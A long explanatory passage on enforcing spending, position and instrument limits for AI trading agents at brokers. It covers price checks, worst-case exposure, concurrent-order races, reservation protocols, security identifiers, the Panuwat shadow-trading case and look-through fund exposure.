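After the incident, Citigroup cut its limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added a hard block in London on baskets over $4 billion. Even the lower limit per stock is about 1,500 times the average sale the trader intended, though other trades may have needed a limit that high.

FINRA's 2026 findings include brokers that set size limits at unreasonable levels for their business, and brokers that could not document why their limits were reasonable. A principal can start from the agent's usual orders when setting a cap. If these range from $200 to $1,000, a $1,500 cap would catch a tenfold error on any of them, while the $5,000 cap would miss tenfold errors on orders of up to $500. The tighter cap is less convenient, because an occasional $3,000 purchase would need two orders or the principal's help.

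The right level also depends on liquidity, meaning how easily a stock trades without moving its price. FINRA found that some brokers ignored how much of a stock normally trades, how much is currently available, and how long the market takes to recover after a large trade. Suppose AAA trades two million shares a day at $50 and BBB trades 1,000 shares a day at $5. A $5,000 order is 0.005 percent of a day's trading in AAA but all of a day's trading in BBB.

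A second cap, set as a percentage of average daily volume, adjusts for this. At 5 percent, the largest order for BBB would be 50 shares, or $250. MIAX offers such a check, using the average of the past twenty trading days. Members must choose a minimum daily volume below which the check does not apply, and MIAX gives 3,000 shares as an example. With that setting, BBB would have no volume limit, even though the limit matters most for that stock.

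Exceptions for certain order types are another weakness. FINRA criticizes brokers for leaving some types out of their price controls, including limit-on-close orders, which execute only in the closing auction. At the NYSE, the setting that rejects market orders does not cover those for the opening and closing auctions, which have a separate setting, so a principal who wants to prohibit all market orders has to turn on both. An agent with access to several order types might pick an exempt one without intending to avoid the cap.

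Limits can also become outdated. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. The firm raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it until after the incident two years later. At 15 percent, the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent threshold would have suspended more.

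### Why the cap needs a price limit

A size cap limits how much the agent can order, but it does not ensure a reasonable price. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier case at Citigroup in which size limits worked and the firm still lost money. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price, so the two orders should have cancelled out.

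The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and entered the first part, for two million shares, in the closing auction with no price limit. The matching sale never reached the market. The large purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The firm then required a senior manager to approve orders without a price limit.

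Requiring a trading agent to set a limit price on every purchase makes the $5,000 cap a real limit on spending, because the order cannot execute above the price used in the check. But the agent may set the wrong limit price. If it types $500 instead of $50, an order for 10 shares passes the check at exactly $5,000. The agent would still pay about $50 a share in a busy market, but in a thin one it might pay far more, up to $500 a share.

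The broker therefore needs to compare the limit price with the market as well. MIAX rejects a limit order to buy priced too far above the best offer, and a limit order to sell priced too far below the best bid. The permitted distance is a percentage or a dollar amount, whichever is greater. The defaults for orders with a limit price from $50 up to $100 are 10 percent and $5. With the best offer at $50.40, MIAX would reject a buy order with a limit of $55.44 or more. It would also reject the agent's $500 order and the earlier order to sell 490 shares at $1.

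These defaults are so wide that they catch only gross errors. Paying 10 percent too much on a $5,000 order costs the principal about $450. Members can reduce the percentage to 1, but MIAX uses the greater of the two distances, so the $5 distance would still apply to AAA unless they lowered it too.

According to *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, US brokers with direct access to an exchange must reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, whether a person or a computer produced them. The limits apply to single orders and to orders "over a short period of time".

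A cap on single orders cannot provide the second kind of limit because it does not restrict the number of orders. In May 2021, a software bug disabled a control against duplicate orders at Citigroup, and the firm's systems generated about 600 orders a second for one stock. Staff took 18 minutes to stop the orders after the exchange noticed, by which time the systems had generated more than a million. At that rate, an agent with a $5,000 cap could order $3 million of shares every second without any single order exceeding the cap.

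## Capping the total position

The broker can check a $2,000 order against the example token's $25,000 position cap only if it knows what the account already holds and what its working orders may still add. The position cap is therefore an aggregate check, meaning that it applies to a running total. The broker may accept an order at 11:00 and refuse an identical one at noon, even though the token has not changed.

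A signed token cannot show how much of the cap the agent has used. Issuing a new token after each trade would not help, because the agent would still have the old one and could present it until it expired. In Schrock's draft, the remaining budget therefore comes only from a shared database, not from a counter in the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives three reasons a genuine credential may no longer permit an action: another agent has used up the shared limit, an earlier attempt at the same action has already succeeded, or the principal has revoked the permission.

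### Worst-case exposure

A cap on the total position needs to count open buy orders as well as the shares in the account. Suppose the agent holds $21,000 in shares and sends ten orders to buy $4,000 each, all with limit prices slightly below the market. None executes at first, so the holdings stay at $21,000 and every order passes a check that counts only shares. A brief dip in prices could then execute all ten and bring the position to $61,000.

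Worst-case exposure prevents this by treating working orders as if they had already executed. For one instrument, let *P* be the current position (negative if it is short), *B* the working buy orders and *S* the working sell orders, all in dollars. The exposure is

*E* = max( |*P* + *B*| , |*P* − *S*| )

*P* + *B* is the position if every buy order executes and no sell order does, and *P* − *S* is the position in the opposite case. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a short position counts toward the cap like a long one. The broker calculates *E* for each instrument and adds up the results:

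| Instrument | Held | Working buys | Working sells | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
| BBB | $6,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| ETF1 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Total | $18,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $24,000 |

The agent now orders another $2,000 of AAA. The total would rise to $18,000 + $6,000 + $2,000 = $26,000, so the broker refuses the order. The broker doesn't count the working sale of BBB, because it may never execute. If it does execute, the total falls to $21,000 and the agent can try again.

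If an agent cannot sell short, its working sells never exceed its holdings, so *P* + *B* is always the larger value and the broker only has to add the holdings and the working buys. The sell side matters when short positions are possible. For example, an agent that holds $2,000 of AAA and has $9,000 in working sells could end up $7,000 short.

NinjaTrader uses this measure for its maximum total exposure, but in contracts instead of dollars. Its documentation describes the exposure as the net position in each contract plus the working orders on the "heavier side". The natural reading of this is the formula above, but a programmer might take the heavier side to be the one with more working orders. If a customer is long four contracts and has working orders to buy two and sell five, that reading gives an exposure of |4 − 5| = 1, but the position would reach 4 + 2 = 6 if only the buys fill.

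The measure is cautious, so it can require more room under the cap than a trade will use. For example, an agent set to buy $4,000 of either AAA or BBB, whichever gets cheaper first, needs $8,000 of room to place both orders.

### Gross, net and open-order measures

The limits that Cboe offers to exchange members use four other totals. Suppose an account starts the day with no shares. The agent buys $10,000 of AAA and sells $4,000 of it again, then places further orders to buy $6,000 and sell $3,000. If the price stays the same, the measures come out as follows:

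| Measure | What it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cboe's gross notional | Executed buys plus executed sells | $14,000 |
| Cboe's net notional | Executed buys minus executed sells | $6,000 |
| Cboe's aggregated gross credit | All buys plus all sells, executed or open | $23,000 |
| Cboe's aggregated net credit | All buys minus all sells, executed or open | $9,000 |
| Worst-case exposure | Holdings plus working buys | $12,000 |

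Gross notional measures how much the agent trades, not how much it holds. It keeps rising if the agent buys and sells the same $4,000 all day, so a cap on gross notional can stop losses from repeated trading that a position cap would allow. Net notional equals the position in this example but excludes the working orders.

Aggregated net credit includes the working orders but subtracts the sells from the buys. Here it is $3,000 below the worst case, because the buys may execute while the sells do not. Aggregated gross credit can't fall below the worst case if the account started the day empty. But completed trades continue to count, so an agent that has sold everything may still be unable to buy.

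Cboe's net totals also combine all of a member's stocks, since members cannot set these limits for a single stock. If an account buys $20,000 of AAA and sells $20,000 of BBB short, its net total is zero, whereas the worst-case formula gives $40,000. If AAA then falls by 10 percent and BBB rises by 10 percent, the account loses $4,000.

A position cap also has to count the shares an account already holds, including those bought on earlier days. But Cboe's definitions mention only executions and open orders, so its totals presumably start at zero each day. If so, an agent could buy $20,000 of shares every day for a week without reaching a $25,000 limit.

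### Why Cboe calls its limits best-effort

Cboe matches buy and sell orders on several computers, called matching units. A separate process receives a record of every trade and keeps running totals. When a total reaches its limit, the process sends the matching units a message to reject the member's new orders and, by default, cancel those already waiting. The message normally arrives in less than a millisecond, but other orders can execute in the meantime.

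A single large order can also push the total past the limit. Suppose the total is $24,000, the limit is $25,000, and a $5,000 order executes against ten waiting orders of $500 each. The second execution brings the total to $25,000 and triggers the limit, but Cboe still lets the order finish, so the total ends at $29,000. Orders that Cboe has forwarded to another exchange may execute before it can cancel them. Orders in an auction stay in place if the limit is triggered after the auction's cutoff time.

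Checking the total position before each order would require every matching unit to read one shared total, which would presumably slow down the exchange. A broker with an AI agent as a customer can accept a delay of a few milliseconds for this check.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires US brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent the entry of orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. Cboe's limits act only after a breach, so they seem better suited as a second safeguard. However, the thresholds in the SEC rule protect the broker's own finances. For a customer with $100,000 in the account, the broker's threshold may be far above the $25,000 that the principal has chosen for the agent.

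### When two orders arrive together

A check before each order can still fail if the broker runs several checks at once. Suppose the exposure is $21,000 and two orders for $4,000 each arrive together. Two processes on the broker's servers handle them:

| Step | Process 1 | Process 2 | Actual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $21,000 | | $21,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $21,000 | $21,000 |
| 3 | Calculates $25,000 and accepts | | $25,000 |
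| 4 | | Calculates $25,000 and accepts | $29,000 |

Both processes calculate correctly from what they read, but together they exceed the cap by $4,000. If each process then saves the total it calculated, the database contains $25,000 while the real exposure is $29,000, and every later check starts from the wrong number.

An agent can exceed the position cap unintentionally. A model can produce two order calls in one reply, and the agent's software may send both at once, so both may be checked against the same starting exposure. The single-order cap limits how much each check can let through. With a $5,000 single-order cap, ten simultaneous checks that all start from $20,000 could let the exposure reach $70,000.

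The remedy Zhou and Zhang describe is to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. A database can do this with a lock, which makes the second process wait until the first has finished. The second process then reads $25,000 and refuses its order.

### Reserve, execute and commit

Schrock's draft builds a full procedure around such reservations. The database keeps three amounts for each grant and calculates

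remaining = total − consumed − reserved

An action then goes through three steps:

1. Reserve. The database checks that the amount fits into what remains and adds it to the reserved amount. It stores the action under an operation ID, which it will not accept a second time.
2. Execute. Just before the order leaves for the exchange, the database checks that the reservation is still valid and that the principal has not revoked the grant. It then moves the amount from reserved to consumed.
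3. Commit. When the result arrives, the database records it as final, without charging the amount again.

An order's amount counts against the limit before the result is known, so if the software crashes just after sending the order, the record already includes it. A crash between reserving the amount and sending the order would leave a reservation with no order behind it, so each reservation has a deadline. If the deadline passes and the database has no entry for sending the order, the order was never sent and the database can release the amount.

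Because sales make room under a position cap, Schrock's procedure for spending budgets needs some adapting. The following version uses the earlier order for 80 shares of AAA at $50, starting from $18,000 in shares and no working orders:

| Event | Held | Working | Reserved | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | $18,000 | $0 | $0 | $7,000 |
| Broker reserves $4,000 | $18,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
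| Broker sends the order | $18,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 30 shares execute at $50 | $19,500 | $2,500 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Exchange confirms that it has cancelled the other 50 | $19,500 | $0 | $0 | $5,500 |

Read literally, Schrock's rule would keep the full $4,000 charged in the last row, because the order reached the exchange. A trading version needs an exception for cancellations that the exchange has confirmed. The agent's request to cancel is not enough, since the remaining shares may execute before the request arrives.

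Schrock's team has built a prototype and tested it against problems including simultaneous overspending and repeated requests. The prototype doesn't yet meet all of the draft's requirements, and nobody has implemented the procedure independently or used it in production.

### Orders with an unknown outcome

Sometimes the connection fails after the broker sends an order and before the exchange replies. The order may have executed, may still be open, or may never have arrived. If the broker assumes that it failed and frees the $4,000, the agent can order the same shares again and end up with twice as many. Schrock's draft therefore keeps the amount charged once the order may have reached the exchange, whatever the outcome. The agent may lose room to an order that never executed, but Schrock considers this safer than letting it use the same authority twice. For a position cap, the broker could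 make another exception and free the room if the exchange confirms that the order never arrived.

The broker should also query the exchange about the original order instead of sending a new one. If it must resend the order, Zhou and Zhang recommend using the same identifier so the receiving service can recognize a duplicate. They point out that this works less well with AI agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. For example, it might replace the order for 80 shares with two orders for 40, which wouldn't look like duplicates because they have new identifiers and different sizes.

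The reservation still keeps the position within the cap. With $18,000 held and $4,000 reserved for the unknown order, the first order for 40 shares brings the exposure to $24,000 and passes. The second would bring it to $26,000, so the broker refuses it. The principal may end up with 120 shares instead of 80.

Stopping an agent does not free the room under the cap taken up by its open orders or by orders whose outcome is unknown. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a permission blocks a retry but does not reveal whether the original request succeeded. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing its in-app agents before release, states that pausing an agent does not cancel orders it has already submitted.

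### Price changes without an order

The agent can exceed a position cap without trading if the price rises. For example, 490 shares of AAA are worth $24,500 at $50 each and $25,480 at $52. Checks on orders can't prevent this because the agent hasn't placed one.

The broker could automatically sell shares to get back under the cap, but this would force the principal to sell a rising stock just because of the cap. It would also create trading costs and possibly a tax bill. Blocking further purchases is usually enough. The principal should then understand that buying stops at $25,000 but the position can still grow past that if the price rises.

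A falling price causes a less obvious problem because it makes room for more purchases. Suppose the agent uses the whole cap to buy AAA at $50 and buys more each time the price drops:

| Price of AAA | Value before buying | New purchase | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | $25,000 in five orders | $25,000 |
| $40 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| $32 | $20,000 | About $5,000 | About $35,000 |

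The position is never worth more than $25,000, but the agent has put about $35,000 into a falling stock. If the company fails, the principal loses all of it.

Counting each holding at its purchase cost would have stopped the agent after the first $25,000. But a holding that has doubled in value would still count as $25,000, although the principal now has $50,000 at risk. The broker could use the higher of cost and market value, which blocks purchases in both cases. With any of these measures, an agent that sells at a loss can buy again without exceeding the cap.

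NinjaTrader avoids the valuation problem by counting contracts, so price changes never affect the total. But the amount of money that a limit of four contracts represents can vary widely from one month to the next.

### Orders that reduce a position

When the position is above the cap, a rule that accepts an order only if the resulting worst-case exposure is within the cap would block sales as well as purchases. If the agent holds $25,480 of AAA and places an order to sell 50 shares, the worst-case exposure stays at $25,480 until the order executes, because the sale may not happen. The broker should therefore also accept any order that does not increase the worst-case exposure.

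NinjaTrader always allows orders that close a position. But once a Cboe member reaches a limit, the exchange rejects its new buy and sell orders. The member can't trade again, even to sell, until it raises the limit above its current total.

An exemption for sales needs an accurate count of the shares still available to sell. Suppose the agent holds 100 shares of AAA and has a working order to sell them at $55. It then adds a stop order to sell the same 100 shares if the price falls to $45. Either order alone would close the position, but if the price swings enough for both to execute, the account ends up 100 shares short. The position cap does not catch this because the position never exceeds 100 shares, long or short. The broker has to compare each sale with the holdings minus the shares already in working sell orders.

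The cap also affects the sequence in which an agent can trade. An agent at its cap that is replacing AAA with BBB must sell AAA and wait for the sale to execute before buying BBB. If BBB's price rises in the meantime, the principal pays more for it.

### One cap for several agents or accounts

A principal may use several agents but want to limit their combined position. If all of them trade in one account, the broker can check every order against the same record. NinjaTrader also counts orders that the customer places without the agent, so a customer's own purchases can use up the agent's limit.

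Accounts at two brokers are harder to combine. Each broker can enforce a $25,000 cap correctly while the agents build up $50,000 between them. Schrock's draft permits a claim of one shared budget only if every component that can approve an action uses the same database, and two competing brokers are unlikely to share one. They could exchange records at the end of the day, but this would reveal the excess only after the purchases. The principal can instead send all orders through one service that keeps the total, or divide the cap, for example into $15,000 and $10,000.

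Dividing the cap among agents leaves part of it unused when one agent has little to buy. Within a single broker, the alternative is to set an overall cap and a separate cap for each agent. Cboe similarly lets a member set one limit for all its orders and others for particular groups of orders, with both applying at once. If the overall cap is $25,000 and each of three agents has a cap of $12,000, a faulty agent can use no more than $12,000 of the total, and the three together cannot exceed $25,000.

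Schrock's method of transferring part of a budget to each sub-agent is stricter. If three sub-agents each request $10,000 from a main agent with $25,000, the database approves two of the requests and refuses the third, even if all three arrive at the same time. The main agent keeps the remaining $5,000. This guarantees each approved sub-agent its share, whereas under an overall cap the fastest agent may leave nothing for the others.

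### A cap set by funding

Robinhood limits the money an agent can use more simply, by having customers open a separate account for it. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the agent can use only the money deposited there. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent cannot trade in the customer's other accounts. Robinhood introduced a credit card for agents at the same time, and for this it instead lets the customer set a spending limit directly (Robinhood, 2026).

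A deposit of $25,000 resembles a position cap of $25,000, but the two behave differently once the agent makes or loses money. The table compares them for an agent that buys only shares and pays for them in full:

| Situation | $25,000 deposit | $25,000 position cap in an account with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sells all its shares for a gain of $5,000 | It can buy $30,000 of shares | It can buy $25,000 |
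| The agent sells all its shares for a loss of $5,000 | It can buy $20,000 of shares | It can buy $25,000 |
| Largest possible loss over time | $25,000 | $100,000 |

The deposit limits the total loss because a share price cannot fall below zero and the agent has nothing else to spend. The position cap only limits how much is at risk at one time. A principal could deposit $25,000 and set a position cap of $25,000, so that gains don't increase the size of the agent's bets.

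A funding cap still requires a record of state, but the broker already keeps one to track the customer's cash. The broker has to set money aside for working buy orders and can run into the same race between simultaneous orders. None of the ten tools Robinhood listed for agents moves money between accounts, so an agent with only those tools could not raise its own cap. The customer can raise it by depositing more money. Someone who deposits another $10,000 after a loss has put a total of $35,000 at stake.

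The deposit may no longer limit the loss if the agent can borrow, sell short or trade certain options. Suppose the agent adds $25,000 of borrowed money to the deposit and buys 1,000 shares of AAA at $50. If the price falls to $20, the shares are worth $20,000 and the account owes $25,000. The principal has lost the deposit and owes another $5,000. A broker would normally sell the shares before the debt exceeded their value, but may not be able to if the price drops overnight. The short sale of 500 shares at $50 would likewise lose $30,000 if the price rose to $110.

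An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a set price until a certain date. The buyer can lose only what the option cost, but the seller can lose much more. If an agent that owns no AAA shares sells an option to buy 100 of them at $55, receives $100 for it, and the share price then rises to $80, the principal loses $2,400. A position cap based on the option's selling price would count only $100.

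The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood, which let agents trade only shares at launch, now also lets them trade options and crypto. Robinhood warns in its overview that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. In its agreement for employee testers, it gives a similar warning about agent accounts that can borrow. That agreement does not apply to customers, but it suggests that Robinhood at least considered such accounts. A principal who relies on the deposit to limit losses should open an account that cannot borrow and prohibit the agent from selling short or selling options that are not fully covered by the account's shares or cash.

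## Permitted and prohibited instruments

An agent can stay under both caps and still buy something the principal never wanted to own. Lists of permitted or prohibited instruments address this. The broker refuses every instrument that is not on a permitted list, whereas a prohibited list makes it refuse only the instruments listed.

The difference matters most for a stock that did not exist when the principal wrote the list. Suppose a company goes public and its stock, DDD, begins trading on Tuesday. If the token only prohibits CCC, the agent can buy DDD within minutes, before it has a price history. With the permitted list in the running example, the agent can't buy DDD until the principal adds it to the list.

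| Instrument | Permitted list only | Prohibited list only | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, on the permitted list | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| CCC, on the prohibited list | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| DDD, newly listed and on neither | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| A stock on both lists by mistake | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row follows the usual rule that a prohibition overrides a conflicting permission. Wrongly refusing an order usually means a delay or a missed trade for the principal, whereas wrongly accepting one can lose money or break the law.

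In the running example, prohibiting CCC has no effect at first, because CCC is not on the permitted list. The prohibition matters if the principal later permits a whole category that includes CCC, such as every stock in a large index. It also keeps the agent from trading CCC if someone adds it to the permitted list by mistake.

The SEC (2010) market access rule requires US brokers to have controls designed to block orders in anything that the broker or the customer is restricted from trading. The rule covers options, exchange-traded funds and bonds as well as shares. A token that permits AAA therefore does not override a restriction on it at the broker. The rule presumably concerns only legal restrictions, so a principal who avoids CCC for ethical reasons still needs a prohibited list.

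At NinjaTrader, once a customer lists any product or contract, the agent can trade only what is listed, even if the entry has no numeric cap. A customer who only wants to cap crude oil at two contracts therefore blocks everything else too. The customer will probably notice when the agent's orders start to fail. Deleting the entry later is riskier, because a connection with no entries presumably allows every product again. A separate switch for "listed instruments only" would avoid both surprises.

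Futures contracts expire. If the customer lists only the December contract, the agent can't open a position in the March contract that replaces it. Listing the whole product presumably covers both.

NinjaTrader's exemption for closing orders makes sense if the principal prohibits BBB while the agent holds $6,000 of it, because the agent can still sell. But if the principal prohibited BBB after learning confidential information about the company, selling may be as illegal as buying. A prohibition should therefore specify whether it covers only purchases or all trades.

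### Asset class and side

If the broker matches orders only by the name of the underlying company, it could accept an order for an option on AAA as an order for AAA shares. An option to buy 100 of those shares might cost $200, far below both caps, yet its value depends on $5,000 worth of shares. Each entry therefore needs a field for the asset class, such as common stock, fund or option.

Shajari tested this kind of restriction in his prototype. The trading profile permitted the action `place_order` for selected stocks:

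- An order for shares of the chipmaker Nvidia passed every check and reached the simulated broker.
- The software refused an order for options as `OUTSIDE_SCOPE`, because it knew the action but the profile did not extend it to that asset class.
- It refused an action named `trade_structured_derivative` as `NOT_EXPLICITLY_AUTHORIZED`, because the profile had never declared that action.

Both refusals came at the first check, before the software consulted the agent's current authority or contacted the broker. The separate codes would help a principal who reads the log, since a wrong asset class may be a mistake, while an undeclared action suggests that the agent has found a new tool. The test shows that the prototype refuses correctly in clear cases, but it is less informative about borderline ones, such as a product that is legally a fund but behaves like an investment made with borrowed money.

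Refusing undeclared actions matters because brokers expand what agents can do. When Robinhood reportedly added options and crypto, a token that only prohibited CCC would have given the agent access to both without the principal deciding to allow it.

The side of the order also needs its own field. Buying AAA, selling AAA that the account owns, and selling borrowed AAA carry different risks, but the two kinds of sale may look identical when the orders arrive. If the account holds 60 shares and the agent sends an order to sell 100, the last 40 are a short sale. US brokers have to mark sell orders as long or short. To apply the token's limits, the enforcement point should work out the side itself, as it does the order's value.

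### Identifying the instrument

A list works only if the broker matches each entry to the right security. The most familiar identifier is the ticker, the short code under which a stock trades on an exchange. Tickers are easy for a principal to read, but they can change, and exchanges reuse them. Until January 2022, META was the ticker of a fund that invested in virtual-world companies. In June 2022, Facebook's parent company began trading under the same ticker. An agent with an old permission to buy META, meaning the fund, could then have bought the company's stock instead.

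The same ticker can be spelled differently in different systems. Berkshire Hathaway's class B shares, for example, appear as BRK.B, BRK/B or BRK-B. If the broker compares tickers character by character, a spelling mismatch with a permitted list blocks a legitimate order, which the principal will probably notice, while a mismatch with a prohibited list lets through an order that the broker should have refused.

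Two international identifiers are more precise. An International Securities Identification Number (ISIN) has twelve characters: a country code, a nine-character national number and a check digit that catches most typing errors. A security has the same ISIN wherever it trades. A Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI) also has twelve characters, but there are separate FIGIs for a share class worldwide, its trading in one country and its trading on one exchange. A FIGI stays the same when the company changes its name or ticker, and it is never reassigned to another instrument.

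| | Ticker | ISIN | FIGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same after a change of ticker | No | Usually | Yes |
| Can later refer to another security | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Specifies the exchange | Only together with the exchange's name | No | At the most detailed level |

An ISIN can also change. When a US company merges every ten of its shares into one, the shares usually get a new ISIN. A prohibition under the old ISIN would then stop applying unless the broker links the two.

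Many companies have more than one class of shares. Alphabet, the owner of Google, has class A shares with one vote each, which trade as GOOGL, and class C shares without votes, which trade as GOOG. Each class has its own ISIN. If a principal prohibits only GOOGL, the agent is still free to buy GOOG, which is nearly the same investment.

The same share can trade in New York in dollars and in Frankfurt in euros under one ISIN, so a principal who wants to permit only the New York listing needs to specify the exchange as well. Many foreign companies also trade in the US through depositary receipts, certificates that a bank issues against shares it holds. These have their own ISINs, so prohibiting the original share's ISIN does not prohibit the receipt.

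To cover a company in all these forms, the principal can prohibit the issuer. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a twenty-character code for a company, and public files link many ISINs to the LEIs of their issuers. A more precise version of the example token's lists might look like this:

```json
"permitted": [
  { "id": "share-class-FIGI-of-AAA",
    "exchange": "New York",
    "asset_class": "common_stock",
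    "sides": ["buy", "sell"] }
],
"prohibited": [
  { "issuer": "LEI-of-CCC",
    "asset_class": "any",
    "sides": ["buy", "sell_short"] }
]
```

The prohibition covers every share class of CCC, its depositary receipts and options on its shares. The agent may still sell CCC shares that the account already owns, but without a permitted entry for CCC, the broker would need an exemption for such sales. The consent screen should show the principal the company's name, because few people would notice a wrong character in an LEI.

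Mergers and spin-offs can make even a perfect identifier misleading. If AAA buys CCC, CCC's shares disappear and a prohibition on CCC no longer matches anything, but the agent can still buy AAA, which now contains CCC's business. In a spin-off, a company turns part of itself into a separate company and gives its shareholders the new shares. General Electric separated its healthcare business in January 2023 and its energy business in April 2024. The aerospace business kept the ticker GE, so a permission written in 2022, when GE was a broad industrial group, now lets the agent buy an aerospace company.

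The account also receives spin-off shares that the agent didn't order. Under a strict permitted list, the agent can't sell them because nobody has added them to it. NinjaTrader's exemption for closing orders would solve this if a broker applied it to shares. The broker could also block new purchases after a merger or spin-off until the principal confirms the affected list entries.

### Exposure through a permitted fund

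The principal can also end up invested in a prohibited company without any merger. Suppose CCC makes up 20 percent of ETF1, the permitted fund in the running example. If the agent puts the full $25,000 into ETF1, $5,000 of that money is in CCC. Every order passes because it names ETF1. If the principal prohibited CCC because it seemed too risky, the account still carries that risk.

The amount in CCC can grow without another order. If CCC's price doubles and the fund's other holdings keep the same value, the $25,000 becomes $30,000, and a third of that, $10,000, is in CCC.

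A leveraged fund uses borrowing or derivatives to multiply an index's daily return, for example by three, so the exposure is larger than the money invested. If the agent puts $25,000 into such a threefold fund, the account gains or loses about as much that day as it would with $75,000 of the index. If CCC makes up 20 percent of the index, the account has $15,000 of exposure to CCC. A one-day fall of 10 percent in the index costs the account about $7,500, but only $25,000 counts toward the position cap.

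The multiple applies to each day separately, which leads to unexpected results over longer periods:

| | Index | $25,000 in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | $25,000 |
| Day 1: the index falls by 10 percent | 90 | $17,500 |
| Day 2: the index rises by 11.1 percent | 100 | About $23,300 |

The index is back where it started, but the principal has lost about $1,700 before fees. The loss still can't exceed the $25,000 invested.

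Inverse funds rise when an index falls, so an agent without permission to sell short can buy one and make much the same bet, and the `side` field will show an ordinary purchase. A fund's asset class may also not reveal what it is exposed to. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats crypto-linked funds as listed securities when analyzing execution, even though the underlying exposure is crypto. A principal who permits stocks and funds but excludes crypto as an asset class could therefore still own a fund that rises and falls with the price of bitcoin.

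### An economically linked company: SEC v. Panuwat

Two companies can be linked even if neither owns shares in the other. Such a link led to an unusual insider-trading case against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the biopharma company Medivation. According to the SEC's announcement of the verdict, republished as InsuranceNewsNet's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024), he used confidential information that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation. The law firm BCLP says he bought options on a competitor's shares, rather than Medivation's shares, shortly after learning about the deal.

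That company was Incyte, and whether it really was a competitor later became a central dispute. *Panuwat Insider Trading Verdict Foreshadows More Civil and Criminal Enforcement*, a legal commentary, summarizes the SEC's argument that the news mattered for Incyte because few companies worked in Medivation's part of the market, so the deal was likely to make Incyte more attractive to other buyers. Incyte's stock did rise. The SEC argued that Panuwat had breached his duty to his employer by misusing its information, and lawyers now call this kind of trade shadow trading.

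A jury found him liable in April 2024. The court ordered him to pay $321,197.40, which the law firm Freshfields says was three times his profit. That puts his profit at about $107,000. The case was civil, and the Department of Justice did not bring criminal charges.

If an agent had placed this trade with a token that prohibited only Medivation's stock, the order would have passed because it was for a different company and asset class. A permitted list would have stopped the order only if the principal had left out Incyte or its options.

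The appeal depends partly on whether a list in Medivation's policy is complete. The policy prohibited employees with confidential information from trading Medivation's securities or those of "another publicly traded company", including "significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat argues that the list is complete and does not cover Incyte, because Incyte and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers. The trial court held that the word "including" made the list a set of examples.

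Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on June 11, 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch". Judge Nguyen suggested that the policy's drafters had chosen the wording deliberately. She also said that the SEC would still win if any evidence showed that the companies competed, even if one jury instruction was wrong. Akin Gump's lawyers concluded that Panuwat might at most get a new trial.

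The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. If it upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the "shadow" theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. Panuwat's side warns that upholding it would let companies adopt vague trading policies, as Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* reports.

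Whatever the court decides, software can't apply a policy that lists only examples. Someone has to decide which companies the policy covers and enter them, and the law does not yet make that easy. After the verdict, Patterson Belknap wrote in *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look* that it still expected the courts to develop a standard for when two companies are "linked". A principal who works in a small industry could prohibit the whole industry instead of guessing which companies are linked. No list, however, can detect or prevent the misuse of inside information about a stock it permits.

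### Limits on exposure

Look-through exposure counts what a fund holds as if the account held it directly. For a company *c*, the broker can calculate

*X* = *D* + Σ ( *V* × *k* × *w* )

*D* is the value of the account's own shares in *c*, and the sum runs over all funds in the account. *V* is the value of the holding in a fund, *k* is the fund's daily multiple (1 for an ordinary fund), and *w* is the weight of *c* in the fund or the index it multiplies. Suppose that the agent holds $10,000 of ETF1, with 20 percent in CCC, and $5,000 of a triple-leveraged fund on an index with 10 percent in CCC. The exposure to CCC is

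$10,000 × 1 × 20% + $5,000 × 3 × 10% = $3,500

Before accepting an order, the broker would also count buy orders that have not yet been filled, as it does for the position cap. The broker would need to convert options into an equivalent number of shares. An option on 100 shares whose price moves 50 cents for every dollar the share price moves counts as about 50 shares, and this number changes with the share price.

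The principal then has to decide how much indirect exposure to allow. A limit of zero would exclude every fund that holds any CCC, which could rule out most broad index funds if CCC is a large company. If CCC makes up 20 percent of ETF1, a limit of $500 would allow up to $2,500 of ETF1. If CCC's weight rises to a third, a $2,500 holding exceeds the limit, and the broker should then block further purchases.

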